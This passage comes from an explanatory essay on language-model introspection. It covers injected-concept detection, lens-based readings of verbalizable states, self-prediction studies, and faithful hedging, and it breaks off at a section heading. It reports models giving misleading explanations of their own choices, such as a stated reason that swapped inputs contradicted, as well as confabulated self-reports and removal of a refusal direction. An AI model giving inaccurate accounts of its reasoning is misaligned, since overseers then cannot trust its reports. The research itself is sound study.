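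Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the difference first appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the better answers alone did not produce it, and neither did training on pairs the researchers had shuffled.

This complicates the argument that preference training can't favour grounded reports because it judges answers without examining the activations behind them. The training never compared a report with the activations it described, yet it made reports of injections depend more on those activations. It may have done the same for reports about meaning, but the experiment doesn't show that.

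Post-training also seems to suppress some reports. When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, detection in Gemma rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Suppression is also a plausible explanation for why the "yes" faded in Qwen's last layers, though nobody has checked whether the same features are involved.

### The part of a model's state that it can put into words

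The injection experiments add concepts from outside the model, but the developer's question is about activity that arose on its own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's 2026 study, offers a way to read some of that activity. The researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens to find the word patterns for their rhyme experiment. The lens can also show which words a model is ready to express at a given layer.

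The lens measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer affects the activations that leave the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over many tokens in 1,000 texts. In symbols, with h for the activations, t for the token where the change occurs and t′ for the same or a later token:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t)

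word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here J is a grid of numbers, with a separate grid for each layer, and W is the model's table for turning final activations into scores for words. "Norm" rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a pattern may lead to a word in one text only by accident. If a pattern makes a word more likely across many texts, the model generally tends to put that pattern into words.

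To test the lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" and changed nothing else, the model answered that it had thought of rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 percent of the time.

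The researchers split full activation patterns for concepts, made in much the same way as Lindsey's, into the part that lens patterns could reproduce and the remainder. The lens part accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variation in each pattern. Swapping that part succeeded in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5 percent. That 5 percent disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from reactivating the lens part in later layers. So most of what a model represents about a concept has almost no direct influence on what it reports.

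A guess that looks arbitrary, such as "apple", may depend on an earlier state. In the study's implanted-thought experiment, Sonnet 4.5's most likely guess when the researchers had implanted nothing was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt, before it had written anything. Lederman and Mahowald looked for "apple" in Qwen's activations before any injection and found almost no trace of it, but they used the cruder logit lens.

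### Using information without being able to report it

A model can use a fact through activity that doesn't affect how it reports that fact. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question. Asked to name the language, the model answered "French". Asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern for "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all these tasks, but swapping it changed only the answers that required naming the language or reasoning about it.

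In another task, the model continued text with lines of roughly equal length and broke its own lines in the right places. It must have been tracking line length, but no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had already been using the information, which became reportable when the task called for it.

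The timing of the question may therefore matter. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model a question before it read a passage. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear, while the model was still reading, when they asked what part of speech would come next. The developer asks about "scale" only after the model has written it, so an interpretation the model can report may first appear while it processes the question.

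### Where a reading of "scale" would fall

Whether the model could report a choice between users and data probably depends on how it arrived at the warning. It may have reasoned that twenty years of records would be slow to copy, and that a slow copy was a risk. Such steps often appear in the lens. When researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", which the model never wrote, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70 percent of 50 such problems on Sonnet 4.5. If "data" or "records" was a step on the way to "scale", the model may well have had a specific meaning to report.

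But "scale could be an issue" is also a stock phrase that a model could write about almost any software project. When the researchers suppressed the strongest lens patterns throughout a text, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, but its predictions relied more on what was generally plausible and less on the particular context. One would expect that kind of processing to produce a warning about scale. If the model produced the phrase this way, its reportable state may have contained neither reading.

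Results from the lens also hint at whether models keep two readings open. The researchers gave the model a blend of the input representations of two country names. In the early layers, its activations reflected the blend in proportion. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, they jumped to one country or the other, even when the two were blended equally. A model could settle on one sense of "scale" just as abruptly. But the country result may not apply here, because a warning about scale can cover both users and data, or just size, while a word can't name two countries at once. About 25 lens patterns are typically active at a time, so both readings could be active together.

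The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could show "users" or "data" but might miss "the time it takes to copy the records". It also shows little in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next word.

A researcher could use these tools to test directly whether the answer about "scale" is grounded. The researcher could read the lens at "but", just before the model wrote "scale", and at "scale" itself. If "data" appeared, the researcher could swap it for "users" at those tokens only and ask the model what "scale" meant. If the answer did not change, the model was probably working from the text, or from activity that the swap did not affect. None of these studies ran that test on an ambiguous word the model had chosen for itself. Lindsey's prefill test comes closest, but it tests whether the model meant to say a word, not which meaning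 the word had.

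## Does a model know more about its own words than an outsider does?

Researchers can also test a model for self-knowledge without altering its internals, by checking whether it explains its own words better than an outsider does. Suppose the developer pastes the migration transcript into another company's chatbot and asks what "scale" meant. If that chatbot is right as often as the one that wrote the warning, the developer gains nothing by asking the original chatbot. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to people when they compared the job-applicant readers with observers who had not seen the file.

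If a model explained its own wording more accurately than an outsider did, that would suggest privileged access, meaning the model can use information about itself that an equally informed outsider cannot. Most of the work in testing for this is making the outsider equally informed.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model, A, to predict its own behaviour and trained a different model, B, on the same facts about A. Then they asked both how A would behave in tasks that neither had seen in training. If A's predictions came only from the training examples, B should have done about as well.

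In a typical hypothetical question, the model had to predict the second character of its response if someone asked it to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Predicting the whole response would have been too easy, because the model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and complete the sentence. In other questions, the model had to predict whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option in a business decision. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

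| Model to predict | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. GPT-4o was the more capable of the two, so a difference in ability can't explain both results. A shortage of examples can't explain both results either, because GPT-4o stopped getting noticeably better at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

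Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would follow. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training contained no questions about the model's own behaviour, but it changed how the model answered other questions too. Where the behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. The gap was widest for questions about ethical choices, at 76 percent against 24. A model that had only memorised a description of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

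The trained models could also partly predict their own probabilities. If a model asked to name an animal would write "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70 percent. Although the models were trained only on their most likely answers, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 points, compared with 23.0 for untrained models and 21.3 for models trained to predict another model. A model that gave "scale" a probability of 40 percent and "downtime" 25 percent might therefore learn to report that the choice was fairly close.

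But the effect did not appear in cases closer to the developer's. Even after training, the models did no better than always giving the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. Llama was right about whether it would give in to a user's influence 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time. Before training, the models could hardly predict themselves at all, and the developer's chatbot has probably not had such training.

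Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by simulating themselves, with earlier layers working out what the response would be and later layers extracting the property in the question. This would explain the failures with long responses, because a model can't work out a whole story internally before writing the first word. It would also limit how much this ability can help the developer, since a model could find out by simulating itself that "scale" was likely to come next, but not what it meant by the word.

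Lindsey similarly thinks that models are better at modelling themselves because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show they are explicitly aware of how they process anything.

### Asking a model about the next word

A model may also predict itself best because no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this explanation on 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were closely related, including versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers training started from. The researchers gave none of the models extra training in self-prediction.

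In one experiment, each model saw the beginning of a text and two possible next words. The researchers measured its preference directly from the probabilities it gave the words. With the invented figures for the migration sentence, the calculation would be:

direct preference = log p("scale") − log p("downtime") = log 0.40 − log 0.25 ≈ 0.47

They also asked the model which word was the better continuation, with the words as options 1 and 2:

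stated preference = log p("1") − log p("2")

They asked the question again with the options reversed, and combined the two results to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option.

If a model has access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match those probabilities more closely than they match those of even a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such effect. The more alike two models were, the better one model's statements predicted the other's probabilities, but a model's statements predicted its own probabilities no better than this similarity would explain. This was true for Wikipedia articles, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

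A similar experiment with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, gave the same result. The models usually identified the grammatical sentence by either measure, so they understood the question. But the strength of their stated preferences correlated only weakly with the strength of their directly measured ones, never above 0.25, even within a single model.

The next-word experiment is relevant to reports about wording because a model's words are chosen using its next-word probabilities. The model wrote "scale" in the warning because it was a likely word after "mostly fine, but". If a model doesn't use those probabilities when asked to choose between "scale" and "downtime", there is little reason to trust its later explanation of why it wrote "scale".

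The experiment leaves some room for doubt. The models judged text quoted in a question, whereas the developer asks about a word in the model's own earlier turn. The models' probabilities also don't show whether a model meant users or data. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

Their result is compatible with Binder's, which depended on special training. But it raises the question of which model should count as the outsider. A close relative of the original model probably processes the same transcript in much the same way. If the original has connected "scale" with users, its relative may well have done so too. A tie between them would show only that the original's answer contained nothing peculiar to that model; the answer could still be grounded. A tie with a very different model would be stronger evidence against recall, because the two share little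 except the text.

### When a report counts as introspection

Under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state by a process more reliable than any available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation.

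They were responding to Comșa and Shanahan, who required only that an introspective report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading they base their answer on. Few people would call this introspection, because anybody could have read the thermometer.

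Song and colleagues thought that language models' temperature reports worked the same way, so they repeated Comșa and Shanahan's test on four models from OpenAI and Google. This time they asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*), at temperature settings from 0 to 2. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

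They then asked models to judge the temperature used to generate a sentence. Some models judged a sentence they had just written. In other cases, the same model or a different one received the sentence and its prompt separately. None of them did better than chance, and the models judging what they had just written had no advantage.

By this definition, the answer about "scale" is introspective only if it is more reliable than what another model could infer from the transcript with a similar amount of computation. It could still qualify even if researchers could find the same information by analyzing the activations with much more computation. This definition fits the developer's interests, since asking the model is worthwhile only if it is an easy way to learn something the text doesn't reveal.

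*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, that an observer who sees only the text cannot reliably recover the information. To meet it, the researchers had models repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score calculated from the models' activations. The text gave no clue to what the score measured. Four open models showed no reliable ability to control the score. The experiment tested control, not reporting, but keeping the text fixed while the internal state varies would also be a good way to test reports about "scale".

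### Better explanations of a model's own answers

More favourable evidence comes from explanations that accompany real answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked models to make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted how the first would judge a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

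gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 30 percent. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again hitting the men. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

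A model doesn't need memory to have an advantage over outsiders. If asked to explain its diagnosis, it can work out again how it weighs age against chest pain and will probably arrive at its usual criteria, whereas another model will arrive at its own criteria. Researchers disagree about how common such advantages are. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of explanations in real conversations, found no self-advantage.

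### Training models to describe their computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about their internal processing, and found the correct answers with interpretability tools. They asked which inputs activated a particular pattern inside a model. They also asked how a model's completion of a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" would change if researchers replaced some activations with ones from a sentence about Rome, and whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the model's answer.

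The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B got the whole answer right after training. The researchers trained a copy of each model to explain the unchanged original.

| Question | Model to explain | Llama's explanations | Qwen's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Replaced activations | Qwen | 54.1% | 64.0% |
| Removed hint | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |
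| Removed hint | Qwen | 14.6% | 62.7% |

When activations were replaced, Llama and Qwen each explained themselves better than the other model explained them. With hints, each model explained itself better than it explained the other, which suggests some benefit from self-knowledge. But Qwen explained how hints affected Llama better than Llama did.

Similarity also mattered when the task was to describe what activates a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The closely related Llama 3 8B did about as well as a copy of the model, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did far worse. The larger model improved when Li and colleagues first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own, so part of the copy's advantage is that it already uses the right internal format. The copy also learned faster than Qwen. With 0.8 percent of the training data, the copy reached 71 percent of its final score,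 while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own. Li and colleagues speculate that training may mainly connect existing circuits to words.

A model's trained explanations can reflect later changes in its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how removing a hint would affect its answers, using examples of its behaviour before training. The training slightly changed that behaviour. On new questions where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations favoured the new behaviour 79 percent of the time, although every training example had described the old one. This happened only when the training also discouraged large changes from the original behaviour.

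Guo and colleagues then transferred activations between similar prompts. Transfers that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the restraint on its behaviour. These transfers are better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, because they link the explanation to activations that influence the answer.

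### Preferences planted by training

In experiments by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, models reported preferences that nobody had ever described to them. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height and natural light, and chose the option with the higher total:

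total = weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned each character's preferences from 50 example choices, without seeing how heavily the character weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats explains very little of the result.

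Training on correct reports for some characters raised the correlations for other characters to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not planted, raising the correlation in GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. In people, the highest correlation the researchers knew of was about 0.80.

The models' earlier choices were not in the conversation, so the models could not have inferred the weights from them. But Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. When the models learned to make those choices, they may also have learned to state the weights, without the statements depending on whatever produced the choices.

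### Shared machinery for choosing and reporting

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined that possibility in Qwen3-32B. They trained it on choices of the same kind but never trained it to report its preferences. At an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By a later checkpoint, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

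The information about preferences had meanwhile shifted to earlier layers. When the researchers removed, layer by layer, what the model had learned, the later checkpoint reacted five or six layers sooner. The 40-layer Qwen3-14B did not normally learn to report accurately, but its reports became much more accurate when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. They suspect that the layers that turn information into words can use a preference only if it is present early enough.

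To find out whether choosing and reporting used the same machinery, they developed a measure called attribution similarity:

1. They trained small add-ons to the early and late checkpoints, each for one new character. They kept 32 matched pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late checkpoint reported its preferences accurately.
2. While a model made choices, they turned its add-on up gradually from zero to full strength and estimated how much each part contributed to the change in the model's output. This gave them a list of scores.
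3. They did the same while the model reported its preferences, which gave them another list.
4. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the scores have the same proportions and 0 if their patterns are unrelated:

similarity = (choice scores · report scores) / (‖choice scores‖ × ‖report scores‖)

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for both choosing and reporting were in layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

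The scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by keeping only the parts of an add-on that mattered most for one task, switching off the rest, and testing the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

A developer can calculate attribution similarity without reading a report or knowing the truth, which would be very useful for a claim like "I meant the number of users" that the developer can't check. But the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlapped, so the measure can distinguish groups of models but can't establish whether an individual model is accurate. Within a single model, the correlation between similarity and accuracy across 100 characters was only 0.20. Atkinson and colleagues also raise the possibility that an accurate model with a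 low score is a correct confabulator, whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

### From a lasting preference to one past word

Macbeth's preferences in flats stay the same from one conversation to the next, and Binder's questions were about what a model would do. But the developer wants to know what happened on one occasion. A model could describe its habits very well and still be unable to recall that occasion.

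Suppose nine in ten of this model's warnings about scale are about the number of users. If the model has learned this about itself, it can answer "the number of users" every time and usually be right. It may well be right more often than an outsider who doesn't know this pattern. But if the twenty years of records prompted the warning this time, the model will wrongly give the same answer with the same confidence.

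Reading the model's explanation more closely would not reveal the mistake. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model may have used a cause that its explanation leaves out. A better test would compare the model's answers about individual words with its internal state when it wrote each one.

### A matching test for "scale"

Such a test would need many conversations in which a model writes an ambiguous word without being asked to and the context leaves both readings open. Researchers would first estimate which reading the model's activations matched more closely. They could train a probe on other conversations where the meaning was explicit, then apply it at "but" and "scale" in the migration sentence.

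They would then ask the model what it had meant, and give an outside model the same transcript and question. To make the comparison fair, they could train both models on the same set of transcripts, each labelled with the reading the probe had found. The result would be:

self-advantage = model's accuracy − outsider's accuracy

If the outsider were right in 70 cases out of 100 and the model in 72, the model's answers would add almost nothing. If the model were right in 85, it would probably be using information the outsider could not get from the text. The most informative cases would be those in which the conversation pointed to users but the activations pointed to data, because the outsider should usually get these wrong.

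This version can't fully rule out the influence of habits or of similarity between models. To do that, the researchers could make two copies of each conversation with exactly the same words. In one copy they would alter the activations behind "scale" to favour users, and in the other to favour data, then end the alteration before asking the question. A reader of the text can't tell the copies apart. If that reader answers "users" with probability p, the expected accuracy over both copies is:

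½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

This is true for any value of p, so neither knowing the model's habits nor being a closely related model would help. If the model scored reliably above 50 percent, its answers would have to depend on the altered state. But artificial alterations may be easier to report than ordinary meanings, so researchers would also need the unaltered version.

Both versions should allow the answer "I had not settled on either" and include conversations in which the activations favoured neither reading. Otherwise a model could score well while always claiming to have meant something definite. If the model showed no advantage in either version, the developer could expect an equally good answer about what "scale" meant from a colleague or another capable model.

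## What makes a model hedge

The developer might instead ask why the model wrote that scale "could be an issue" rather than "would be". A model will usually answer that it was unsure. Any colleague would guess the same, but this answer is easier to test than one about what the model meant by "scale", because researchers can measure how sure a model is of a claim. If the model was almost certain that scale would cause trouble, something other than uncertainty must explain the "could".

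### Four possible causes

The model may have hedged because it had low confidence in its claim. If so, its hedges should appear mostly on claims that it contradicts when asked the same question again in fresh conversations.

The model may also have been confident that the size of something would cause trouble, but not about which thing. Suppose ten fresh answers all warn about scale, six because of the number of users and four because of the amount of data. The model is fully confident in the warning, but the two readings have an entropy of 0.97 bits. If this uncertainty caused the hedge, the model should be less likely to hedge once the developer mentions that the company has few users and twenty years of records.

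Training may have given the model a cautious or polite style. It would then hedge claims it is sure of about as often as claims it doubts. To detect this, researchers could compare the model's hedging before and after a stage of training. They could also tell the model to write bluntly and check whether the hedges disappear while its confidence stays the same.

The hedge may also just be part of a stock phrase. Researchers could test for this by holding the model's confidence fixed and changing the topic. If the hedge is a habit, the same degree of doubt would produce "could" in advice about databases and some other wording in advice about restaurants.

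Several causes can contribute to a single hedge. If habit alone would give "could" a probability of 50 percent and doubt raises it to 60, then the model's later explanation, "I was unsure," is true but leaves out habit, the larger cause.

### Comparing the wording with the confidence

Hedging is faithful when its strength matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the claim is true. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measures this by splitting each response into claims and giving each claim two numbers between 0 and 1.

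Decisiveness is how sure the wording makes the model sound. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored it from examples. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.67 for short answers and 0.68 for longer texts. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a newer judge model reached 0.88 on short answers.

Intrinsic confidence is how far the model agrees with itself. The researchers put the same question to the model 20 more times, and the judge compared each new answer with the original claim. An answer counted as 1 if it supported the claim, 0 if it didn't, and 0.5 if the judge couldn't tell. The average was the model's confidence. The score for a response with N claims is:

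faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × sum of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula with sentences in place of claims.

Suppose "could" has a decisiveness of 0.5, and nine of ten fresh answers agree that scale will be a problem, which gives a confidence of 0.9. The gap is 0.4, so the claim scores 0.6. "I was unsure" misdescribes this hedge, because the wording suggests an even chance while the model gives the same answer nine times out of ten. If "the migration should be mostly fine" has a decisiveness of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.85, its gap is 0.05. The average gap is then 0.225 and the whole response scores 0.775, so a response can score fairly well even when one of its hedges is badly matched.

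If the fresh answers only repeat that scale "could be an issue", the measure shows agreement that trouble is possible, not that it will happen. A tester would have to ask a question that requires a definite answer, such as whether the copy will finish in one night. The confidence figure can also be inflated if a warning about scale is a stock phrase, because the model may produce it in every run without having assessed this migration.

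### How well models do

To compare models, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. On this scale, a model that never hedges gets about 0.5, because numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.5 away from 1. They tested 16 models on ten sets of questions covering facts, mathematics, science and common sense. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answers contained no hedges even when the fresh answers disagreed widely. With the best of several simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

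Liu and colleagues then wrote longer instructions that told a model it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedges. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the longer instructions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction in 83 percent of comparisons.

However, a model could also score 0.75 by giving one-claim answers that all read as 0.5, since evenly distributed confidence levels are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a model hedges more when it is less sure. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence shows this better, and it was weak. Under the simpler prompts, it was between −0.22 and 0.23 across the sets of questions for 14 of the 16 models.

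A model might still hedge consistently in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever eight in ten fresh answers agree, although readers take the word to mean something weaker. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences that contained it. They then used this average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

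| Model | Error, same set of questions | Error, different set | Spread between hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the hedges' averages divided by their mean, with unhedged sentences counted as one more category. If GPT-5's hedges had a mean of 0.8, a spread of 0.16 would make the standard deviation about 0.13, which is narrow for a vocabulary that runs from "possibly" to "almost certainly". In every model, the predictions were also worse when the researchers applied averages from one set of questions to another, so the same hedge went with different levels of confidence in different tasks.

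Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developer may be able to infer from "could" that the model was somewhat less sure than if it had made a flat statement, but can infer very little from the choice of "could" over "probably".

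Liu and Cohan also gave four models a *MetaFaith*-style instruction. The spread between hedges shrank in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the suspicion that such instructions make models hedge more without choosing their hedges more selectively.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

A decisiveness score depends on how people read the words, and people read some of them very differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers to the rest. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

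The human average for "possible" is misleading, because some people put the word near 0 and others near 50. People also don't give opposite words numbers that add up to 100. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85, while the models' add up to about 96.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had five crowd workers rate the confidence of each of 10,000 hedged sentences. They kept a rating only if it fell within one standard deviation of careful raters' average for sentences at the same confidence level. If the other workers had read the sentences as the careful ones did, roughly two thirds of the ratings should have been kept, but only a quarter were. Some workers were plainly not paying attention, such as those who rated a refusal to answer as fully confident, but carelessness may not account for all of the disagreement.

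*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a hedge as a distribution of readings, with one number for the average and another for how closely readers agree. In the worked example, half the readers might take "could" to mean 0.3 and half 0.7. The average is still 0.5, but the gap from the model's measured confidence of 0.9 is 0.6 for one group and 0.2 for the other. Both groups would read the model as less sure than its fresh answers suggest, so the conclusion about "I was unsure" still holds. If the measured confidence were 0.6, the two groups would disagree about whether the hedge was too strong or too weak.

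Models that score decisiveness may be biased themselves. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Belem and others in which models assigned the same expression a higher number when they treated the statement it qualified as true. A judge model that treats scale as dangerous might therefore score "could" as stronger in a warning about scale than a judge model that doesn't.

How people read a model's hedges predicts its errors better on some tasks than on others. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the values people gave to 115 expressions of uncertainty, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. They told GPT-4o to express its uncertainty in words and used these values to predict which of its answers were wrong. On science questions, this worked better than two standard measures based on the model's probabilities or repeated answers. On school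 mathematics problems, it did worse than chance.

### When the right degree of doubt is in the prompt

In ordinary advice, a poorly matched hedge could come from misjudged confidence or poor word choice. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, separated these causes by giving nine models the numbers in the prompt, as 100 predicted probabilities for an event such as a flood or a sighting of the northern lights. The models had to choose one of seven expressions for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

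GPT-5.4 chose the same expressions every time it saw the same case. For likelihood, it scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of whether stronger expressions went with higher numbers. For certainty, it scored only 0.37, and no other model exceeded 0.40. All the models kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". Giving them the exact likelihood and a number for the strength of the evidence did not help, so the researchers concluded that the difficulty was in turning numbers into words.

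The low scores for certainty may exaggerate the problem. Near the middle of the probability scale, the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points and the most certain about 1.6. Someone who saw one case at a time might reasonably call either "somewhat certain". The measure also penalised models for never using some expressions. When the researchers scored the answers by the variance of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. They also accept that some of the moderate language may be appropriate caution.

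The experiment gives some evidence that habit is a cause. With the numbers held fixed, most models' scores changed with the topic, although neither high stakes nor any particular subject had a consistent effect. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected. The results also show that a model can be consistent without being accurate, since a model that uses "somewhat uncertain" in every run may use it for nearly everything.

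### Questions with a missing piece

If models hedged because a question could be read in more than one way, they should hedge more when a question doesn't specify what it is about. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared such incomplete questions with complete ones. Models had to guess what the user was referring to in the incomplete questions, and 52 percent of their answers to them were wrong. But they hedged 27.3 percent of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3 percent of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Among correct answers, hedging rose from 8.2 percent for complete questions to 16.4 percent for incomplete ones. The models mentioned the missing information or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 attempts to answer an incomplete question.

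An open question can produce some hedging, but usually doesn't. If the developer's model explains that it wrote "could" because it didn't know whether users or data would be the problem, it is giving a reason that models rarely state when it applies. The explanation may still be true here, but a model that had noticed the gap could have asked how many records there were.

In the same experiment, hedges were generally a weak sign of error. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, so about three quarters of the mistakes had no hedge.

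### A direction for hedging inside the model

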